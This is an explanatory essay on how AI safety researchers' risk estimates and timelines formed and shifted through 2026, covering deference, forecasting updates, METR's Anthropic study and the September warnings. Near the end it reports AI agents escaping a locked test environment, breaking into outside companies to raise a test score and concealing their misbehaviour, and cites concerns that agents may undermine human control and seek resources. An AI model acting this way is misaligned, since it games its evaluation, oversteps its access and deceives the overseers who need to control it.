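Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, its main funder and the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It also reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends, partners and former colleagues at the leading AI companies. Transformer warns that people in such a small world may mistake groupthink for truth. A reader replied on Transformer's site that most participants in the MATS training programme publish at mainstream conferences, and that forecasters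 who expect AI to transform the world within years have collaborated with writers who expect it to behave like a normal technology.

The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also disagreed with standard views in the field more often than the interviewer had expected. This counts against a monoculture, but less than it might seem, because the interviewer asked them to answer from their own model of the world and not defer to others. Their conclusions might have been more alike if they had taken their colleagues' opinions into account.

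Another way to look for independence is to check whether anyone repeats the research. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, one person did all the coding, and the pilot had no comparison with ordinary machine-learning papers, which may be no better. Still, if independent checks are rare, a reader who finds the same claim in five papers can't assume that five teams have confirmed it.

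### What researchers feel able to say

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. As a result, later academic researchers became wary of predictions and emphasised rigorous current results over forecasts.

Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, saw the effect at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California. He remembers the three main groups there as people from technology companies, academics and futurists. A stranger sat down beside him and began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen, which he found comically forward. Less than a decade later, he was writing an essay about whether to let AI systems design their own successors.

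A norm against speculation can stop a warning from spreading even when no one has judged it false. An academic who thinks catastrophe is plausible but has no experimental evidence for it may keep quiet, so colleagues hear from fewer worried researchers than there are. The result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but think that few others do.

The alignment community has almost the opposite norms. Members expect one another to put numbers on uncertain events. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, for example, gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and adds that deferring to other experts would not lengthen the forecast by much. This is close to what Clarke asked for, because readers can see how much of the estimate is the commenter's own. But people can easily repeat the number without that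 note, and after a few repetitions they may forget where it came from.

The community also rewards long conceptual arguments. On LessWrong, such arguments get quick, detailed discussion even without an experiment. Its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people who have gained the trust of existing members, and according to Transformer, a job in alignment research is not enough to get in. These norms put some sceptics at a disadvantage. A researcher who thinks chains of abstract reasoning are unreliable may have little to contribute except that opinion, and may stop reading.

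AI companies also filter the research they publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said staff avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Outsiders who rely on a company's papers may therefore see a more optimistic selection of its research than its staff do.

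By October 2026, Conitzer found it harder to sort people into groups. Academics were still somewhat more cautious, but AI could already do so much that discussing the danger required less speculation. At an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, he joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. Everyone in the group was sceptical of going ahead, but their conditions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had been imagining fundamentally different outcomes. Researchers can thus come to share a sense of alarm before they agree on what will go wrong.

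### What the word "doomer" does

"Doomer" is an informal and usually dismissive name for someone who expects an AI catastrophe. People may apply it to a researcher who puts the risk at 10% and wants better testing, or to one who puts it at 99% and wants a worldwide halt. The label classifies people by their estimates, so changing an estimate starts to look like changing sides. An academic who moves from 1% to 10% may worry about being taken for a crank. A safety researcher who moves from 30% to 1% may disappoint friends and have to explain why they still work in the field.

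Group membership also affects whom people listen to, because people who are suspicious of a group discount its message before hearing the argument. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the alignment community as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

People worried about AI risk can also react to their critics by moving further from the critics' views. A commenter on Clarke's post called this "anti-deference", citing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning alone can produce human-level AI. The commenter suggested that if nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, people might respond to his doubts by expecting such AI even sooner. By Bayes' rule, that would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to express doubt when human-level AI is near than when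 it is far off.

Social pressure produces a different kind of agreement from an information cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when groups punish dissent, conformity becomes more robust as more people conform. One good experiment might break an information cascade, but where dissenters fear losing friends or funding, the same experiment might change people's minds without their saying so.

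The evidence about labels is anecdotal, and none of it shows how much a word like "doomer" changes anyone's estimate of the risk. Conitzer's experience suggests that the old divisions may be weakening.

### Did people change their minds, or did different people join?

A community can become more pessimistic without persuading anyone. Imagine 120 researchers, of whom half put the risk at 10% and half at 30%, so that the average is 20%. The average can rise to 25% in three quite different ways:

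| What happens | Researchers at 10% | Researchers at 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| 30 of the less worried change their minds | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 120 worried newcomers join | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 40 of the less worried leave | 20 | 60 | 25% |

In all three cases, a quarter of the community ends up at 10% and three-quarters at 30%. An anonymous survey taken afterwards would give the same results in each case, so even someone who saw the full spread of answers could not tell which case had occurred.

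Far more people now want to join the field. Applications to MATS, for example, rose about twentyfold in three years. Existing members have a motive to recruit people like themselves. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post about bringing people into AI safety, describes newcomers who reason that recruiting two others like them would double their impact. The post calls this a "pyramid scheme argument", because if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research.

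Researchers who leave the field could raise or lower the average pessimism among those who remain, depending on whether they leave because they no longer see much danger or because they have lost hope.

Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to separate persuasion from selection, for example among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026. They would record each person's estimate before or soon after joining, repeat the question every year, and keep contacting those who leave. They could calculate how much of a change in the average came from people who stayed and how much from arrivals and departures. Researchers cannot calculate this from Grace's surveys, but inviting a random sample of past respondents to answer again would be a cheap start.

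Even then, estimates could rise among people who stayed because of colleagues, arguments or news about AI that everyone had read. It would help to ask each time for both the estimate a person reaches from their own reasoning and the one they hold after taking account of what others think. If only the second rose, deference would be the likely cause.

Training programmes offer a better test of how immersion in the community affects beliefs. MATS now turns away most applicants, so some of those it accepts must have almost the same scores as some it rejects. These two groups should be about equally worried about AI risk when they apply. If the accepted group were clearly more pessimistic a year later, selection could not easily explain the difference.

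## What do researchers who changed their minds say changed them?

Researchers who have publicly become more worried about AI mostly attribute the change to what new systems can do, and seldom to anyone's warning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave this reason in 2023, and several well-known forecasters gave a similar one in November 2026. Hinton and Bengio had both heard the main arguments years earlier, so why did it take impressive systems to change their minds?

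### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton was already pessimistic about AI in 2015. In a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom that November, Raffi Khatchadourian reported Hinton saying that political systems would use advanced AI to terrorise people, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But Hinton did not expect such AI before 2070, and he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

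Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away and no longer thought so. Within days he was suggesting 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He explained to *MIT Technology Review* that the largest language models had at most about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain yet knew far more than any one person, so perhaps they had a better way of learning. Copies of a model can also each learn something different and then share it all at once, which people can't do. Hinton therefore attributed his change of mind to the systems' abilities and to some reasoning of his own about where those abilities came from. He had accepted the case for danger eight years before, so he mainly changed his estimate of when such machines would arrive.

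Bengio also credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with changing his mind. When he read Russell's argument, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. By the summer of 2023 his estimate, like Hinton's, was 5 to 20 years. He says more than Hinton does about the emotional barrier that had held him back.

Bengio and Hinton both talked about family on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025. Bengio recalled realising in 2023 that he could not be sure his small grandson would have a life 20 years later. Hinton said he had not come to terms with what superintelligence could do to his children's future. Love for a grandson is a good reason to take a risk seriously and speak up about it, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Bengio also cited chatbots, and his two explanations are compatible if the chatbots convinced him that the danger was close and his grandson made him act.

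Seeing GPT-4 was evidently not enough to change every expert's mind. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, saw the same chatbots and was not alarmed. He told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was ridiculous, and that people who found a system unsafe would not build it. He also thought language models were a long way from human-level intelligence.

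### Three changes in November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the predicted date much earlier. Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is not a researcher but interviews many of them, announced a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

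The third change was Paul Christiano's. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when Patel (2026) interviewed him in *Paul Christiano*, but he spoke as a private citizen. The reasons in the table come from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

| Who | Earlier position | Position in November 2026 | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected fast progress most strongly, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | All the authors think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down | Mainly METR's study of Anthropic |
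| Patel | Early in 2026, superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away | By 2030, and plausibly in 2027 | Results in mathematics, METR's study, company data, debates |
| Christiano | A "hypothetical risk at some point in the future" | Risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and a severe risk even within 6 to 12 months | Hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, METR's study |

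In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that AI systems lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them much less useful at work. He still thinks so, and complains that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. But he now doubts that this weakness will delay superintelligence, because AI systems are best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and he thinks AI research contains a lot of those. For example, a researcher can measure how well a new model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. If narrow systems are good at that kind of work, they could build more general ones.

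One critic replied that most of the work is deciding what to measure, since a model can often score well without the ability the test is meant to detect. Patel answered that in this kind of training, lower loss on unseen text is itself progress rather than a proxy for it, and that past breakthroughs in learning methods improved scores in many areas at once.

He also cites measurements from two companies. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The spending figures don't measure how much the agents helped, and both companies sell AI, so they have a reason to favor high numbers. METR's study carried more weight because METR is independent.

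### What METR measured at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small METR team that spent 11 weeks on a study between August and October 2026. The team went through Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main result is that Anthropic's models began improving faster on an index that combines scores on many tests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, they had been gaining about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up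 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

The figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress may be slower on work that doesn't. Outsiders also can't check some of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who changed a forecast because of the study was partly trusting METR's judgement of evidence that was not public.

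The November changes were also much less independent of one another than a list of names suggests. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, also relies on METR's study, calling it substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard Christiano's interview. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, says that the interview reinforced this shift and that Christiano's standing gives his words considerable weight. This deference is reasonable and unusually candid, but counting METR, the AI Futures Project, Patel, Christiano, Jurkovic and Häggström as six independent sources would count one study several times. The mathematical results are separate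 evidence, and many of them come with proofs that a computer can check.

### Researchers who moved less, or in the other direction

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast about three weeks after METR published its study. Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He doubts the "software-only singularity", in which AIs with a fixed supply of computer chips and data keep finding more efficient methods until a decade of progress fits into months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. METR had measured a roughly twofold speed-up, and Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to predict a feedback loop that continues through many further multiplications.

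Even so, Erdil may have moved somewhat, since Patel had titled an April 2025 episode with him and a colleague "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20% chance of something so drastic already calls for a serious plan, so they differed less on policy than on the date.

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert was unconvinced in September 2026. He had not seen METR's study, but he had watched employees of OpenAI and Anthropic become alarmed. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) gave three reasons for expecting slower progress. The research that AI can automate is too narrow to speed up everything else, each additional parallel agent helps less than the last, and building a strong model also depends on computing power and office politics, which AI can do little about. He suspected that the anxious, competitive culture of San Francisco's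 AI companies amplifies any worry. He also quoted the researcher Richard Ngo, who complained of "bandwagoning" towards an early singularity and expected the believers to be right about the direction but wrong about the date. Lambert admitted that the companies might have seen frightening breakthroughs he didn't know about.

Evidence has moved forecasts both later and earlier, as it should if forecasters are following it. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to models that could complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August, but progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure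 they later raised to about 75%. Forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the group's forecasts slightly in August.

All these people revised their predicted dates. Fewer have publicly lowered their estimate of how likely catastrophe is, though some concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did, partly because of how governments and the public had responded.

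### Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating

Soon after the release of GPT-4, Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose talk on power-seeking AI did badly in Gates and Burns's pilot study, wrote an essay about how impressive new models kept making many previously unworried people much more worried about AI. He thinks this reaction makes sense for anyone who did not expect AI to improve so fast, but much less sense for people who did.

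His argument relies on a rule that also applied to the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that next year's models will raise the researcher's estimate of catastrophe to 40%. Today's estimate should then be at least 20% (0.5 × 40%). If the researcher expects to be at 10% otherwise, it should be 25%.

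In general, if someone gives a chance *q* to later holding a probability of at least *h*:

probability now ≥ *q* × *h*

Nobody should put more than a 50% chance on their estimate doubling. A researcher who dismisses the risk at 1% has to be at least 90% confident that their estimate will never reach 10%, however capable AI becomes. Carlsmith asks such people whether they are that confident.

The rule allows researchers to predict which way their estimates will probably move, though people often think it doesn't. Imagine a researcher who is 80% sure that human-level AI will exist by 2040, and thinks it would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe. Their estimate today is 8%. There is an 80% chance that the AI will arrive and their estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that it won't arrive and their estimate will fall to zero. The average is still 8%, even though the researcher will probably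 become slightly more worried.

Carlsmith attributes the larger jumps to a gap between what he believed and what he felt. He had taken the argument seriously for years, but remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to believe that it would all become computers. When he tried the latest language models, their abilities fit his explicit beliefs, because he had expected rapid improvement, but he still felt alarmed. He compares this to learning from a scan that you have months to live. You always knew you would die, but learning when and how makes it real. He advises imagining the future systems now, and being as worried today as you expect to be when you meet them.

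Hinton's change of mind fits the rule fairly well. He had expected human-level AI no earlier than 2070, and GPT-4 was evidence that this was wrong, so he should have changed his estimate. The same applies to Bengio. We can't use the rule to judge whether they changed their estimates by the right amount, or whether they should have predicted such systems from the trends of the previous few years. Someone would break the rule most clearly by predicting GPT-4's abilities and still becoming much more worried on seeing them.

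This rule also permits the AI Futures Project's jump, at least in principle. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance, and would go to 60% after a finding they consider 4% likely, needs to come down only to about 18% if the finding never arrives. A consistent forecaster can therefore change their estimate a lot after surprising news, but it is harder to judge whether the news should have surprised them.

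Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines had become shorter, but many of the changes looked to him like people making up for an earlier failure to update. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supports him in part. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts less. Todd had underestimated it too, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. People who keep erring in one direction should correct for it before the next result comes in. But these errors all concern one fast stretch of progress, so they are not independent, and forecasters who had overcorrected in early 2025 would have been disappointed that August.

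### Sooner, or more dangerous?

Most of these changes were about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it sooner will estimate a higher risk for the coming year, even if their view of how dangerous it would be stays the same.

Christiano's numbers illustrate this. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of takeover at around 10%. Dividing the second by the first gives about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives. Suppose that a year earlier he had held the same 30% estimate but had thought superintelligence had only a 1 in 30 chance of arriving within twelve months. His takeover risk for that year would have been 1%, and the whole rise to 10% could have come from timing. The division is rough because his 10% allows for some precautions and the one in three does not. He thought the risk would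 be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the world Christiano described was remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing. Mowshowitz also summarises him as seeing a 50% chance of a disastrous end if companies go as fast as they can. Christiano's earlier p(doom) was 46%. He had also spoken out in September, so his concern predates the November podcast.

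In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so faster progress would leave less time to learn how. But faster progress does not mean that present systems pose a high risk of catastrophe. On the day METR published its study of acceleration, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

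The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless companies slowed down substantially. Listeners who heard only the introduction would have thought his forecast was bleaker than it is.

### How far to trust the reasons people give

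People can't reliably identify what caused their own beliefs, and they tend to remember the causes as neater than they were. Bengio described his worry about his grandson more than two years after the events, when he was already famous for his warnings. Patel is reconstructing a past view when he writes that early in 2026 he would "probably have said" superintelligence was most of a decade away. Records made at the time are better evidence. Khatchadourian wrote down Hinton's views in 2015, before either of them knew what would happen, and the AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts that anyone can compare.

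A dated forecast shows that someone's view changed, but not why. "New evidence changed my mind" is also a more respectable explanation than "all my friends were worried" or "I got scared", particularly for a scientist. Kokotajlo said he felt fear, sadness and anger when he reposted his group's forecast, 凤凰网 reported. By his account, the emotions followed the forecast. An outsider can't rule out that they also partly influenced it, though METR's study gave his group a specific reason to change its forecast, and the group explained in detail how the numbers changed. Patel, to his credit, mentions months of debating people as well as the measurements.

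Famous cases are also a poor sample, because the press is more likely to cover a pioneer who turns against his own field than a professor who reads the same papers and still puts the chance of disaster at 5%. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that between 2022 and 2023, while Hinton and Bengio were changing their minds, the typical researcher came to expect human-level AI sooner but did not come to think disaster was more likely.

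Self-reports are most useful when researchers make them before changing their minds. In September 2026, Lambert wrote that his expectations would shift if there were a foundational breakthrough of the kind that takes imagination, but not if thousands of agents were doing well-specified work. If he later becomes alarmed, readers will be able to check whether such a breakthrough had happened or whether something else changed his mind.

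## Did the warnings of September 2026 change researchers' views or reveal them?

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and several estimated the probability. Most of those who gave reasons described a belief they already held or pointed to what AI systems had recently done. None of the best-known speakers said that someone else's warning had changed their mind.

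### What employees had already signed in July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

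Before the end of the month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The list later grew to 1,386 names. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a pause, but wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time" and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter gives no probabilities and does not mention extinction.

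Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Others emphasised surprise, including Matthew Rahtz of Google, who found the recent pace of progress a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. A signature alone doesn't show whether a person signed because they feared extinction, because AI was advancing faster than they had expected, or because they thought governments should have a way to slow it down.

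Signing the letter was probably fairly safe for employees. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander gave perhaps a 30% chance to a rumour that the two companies were behind the letter. He thought one of its benefits was letting everyone at these companies know that senior management approved of favouring a slowdown. The letter is therefore poor evidence of courage, but it shows that many employees were openly uneasy about the pace of AI six weeks before the September warnings.

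### What each person said in September

The September warnings began before the famous resignation. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic two days later, in a thread of seven posts. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his other former employer, of gambling with people's lives. According to TechSpot, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand the stakes but race anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, which went well beyond the July letter.

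According to The Next Web, Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore a judgement about the race, not a report of a particular violation.

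Evan Hubinger posted his reply, with its estimate of more than 10% within a decade, 83 minutes after the post he was answering, going by the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Other staff joined in over the next day. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, Fortune (2026) reported. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

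On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. (In November he gave a one-year figure nearer 10%.)

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to pace its progress, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. At the end of the month, the non-profit Palisade Research released video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem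 Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These statements mixed three kinds of content:

| Speaker | Factual claim | Personal estimate | Criticism of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Senior people voice fears in private that they soften for the press | No number of his own | OpenAI and Anthropic are not acting responsibly |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence | Extinction: above 10% within a decade | None; he believes Anthropic is trying its best |
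| Marks | In general, more senior staff are more concerned | Extinction is possible within a few years | Companies build under commercial pressure |
| Christiano | OpenAI predicts it may be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months | Loss of control: 4% in one year, 15% in three | The industry is not on track to make the risk acceptable |
| Nanda | None reported | Extinction: at least 10%, no time limit reported | None reported |

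The first three factual claims describe people and plans, not the behaviour of AI systems, but they can still be informative. A reader who had assumed that Anthropic knew how to control a superintelligence had good reason to worry more when the person in charge of that research said it did not. The estimates are harder to use because Christiano's are for loss of control, after which he thinks most people *could* die, so his 15% over three years cannot be compared directly with Hubinger's 10% over ten.

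### Had researchers been hiding what they thought?

*Preference falsification* means misstating one's views because of social pressure. It can produce pluralistic ignorance. For example, ten researchers at a seminar might all privately think AI could be catastrophic. If each calls the idea speculative to avoid looking foolish, and hears the other nine do the same, each concludes that nobody else is worried.

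A single person can then set off a sudden change. Suppose the first of ten researchers will speak up unprompted, the second once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten will eventually speak, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. But if the second researcher had wanted to hear from two people instead of one, only the first would have spoken. The same warning can therefore lead everyone in one group to speak, but only one person in a nearly identical group.

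Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a "preference cascade", a name for this kind of chain reaction. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) agrees with that label and argues that the thread spread so widely because people still working at the companies confirmed it.

Coxon's claim that senior people play down their fears in the press fits preference falsification. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify the claim, but several colleagues supported him. Anna Wang, who had worked at DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Staff who thought Coxon was exaggerating may have kept quiet, so the replies can't be used to estimate how common the fear was.

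Softening a view is also milder than falsifying it. An executive who speaks of "serious risks" while privately putting the chance of extinction at 10% has not said anything they disbelieve, even if the audience gets the wrong impression. Christiano seems to have softened his view openly. Commenters on his statement discussed his note that, as a director, he was writing more softly than he otherwise would. One still found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

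Some leaders had already been open about their views. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the day after Coxon's thread that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. He had previously put it at 10–20%.

Pluralistic ignorance describes the situation inside the companies less well. Coxon had heard the fears himself, Wang knew that her peers shared them, and Marks knew his colleagues' opinions well enough to say that concern rose with seniority. The people who had misjudged researchers' beliefs were mostly outsiders. Axios described an online panic that began when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction.

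Insiders who knew that their colleagues were worried may still have been unsure who would say so publicly or support a slowdown. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. If he was right, employees learned in July that many others would put their names to a public concern, and Coxon's colleagues already knew this when they backed him in September.

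No anonymous survey appears to have asked company researchers for both their own estimate of the risk and their guess at their colleagues' median estimate. Such a survey could test for pluralistic ignorance. If the guesses were much lower than the actual median, staff would have been underestimating one another's concern.

### Persuasion, incidents or publicity?

The responses to Coxon suggest that his colleagues already shared his concern. If he had persuaded them, at least some of them should have described changing their minds after reading him. Hubinger instead wrote within an hour and a half about what "we really do earnestly believe". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. The figures were not new to people in the field either, since the safety leaders surveyed in February had given a median of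 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

Some of the thousands of researchers who posted nothing may have become more worried when they read Hubinger's number, particularly academics who had assumed that company staff exaggerate to impress investors. Nobody appears to have questioned the same researchers before and after 8 September, so the size of any effect is unknown.

There is better evidence that events had already changed people's views. Christiano said he "now" saw a near-term risk, which he attributed to the recent trajectory of AI's capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He wrote that because companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, the agents might learn to undermine human control, seek resources and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than theoretical.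 The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious example, because the agents broke the rules to raise a score. Martin adds, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that they organised themselves and concealed their misbehaviour.

Christiano said in his statement that Pachocki's post resonated with him, but he did not mention Coxon's. The press still treated the statement as part of the response to Coxon, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented Christiano as one of the people backing the warning. Someone reading only the headline could easily think that Coxon's resignation had prompted Christiano's view, which he based on other evidence.

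Alexander found it hard to understand why the July break-in shook Altman, who had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something of the kind. Carlsmith's rule about predictable updating supports this criticism if Altman really had expected it. But someone who expected such a break-in eventually could still learn from it that the danger is closer than they thought. Alexander also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for taking reassurance from how little harm the break-in did, comparing this to deciding cancer isn't so bad because the first symptom is a mild cough.

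The same events also made some worried people more hopeful. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Coxon thought incidents like the July break-in had made agreements between American companies to pace development more viable. Alexander calculated from Daniel Kokotajlo's published forecasts that, after the July letter appeared, Kokotajlo became a few percentage points more confident that humanity would survive. So an alarming event can make catastrophe seem nearer but also less likely, because it prompts a response.

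Publicity explains why September looked like a sudden change of opinion. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a similar complaint about neglected safety, had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, note that the warnings were not new, since Anthropic began when worried employees left OpenAI.

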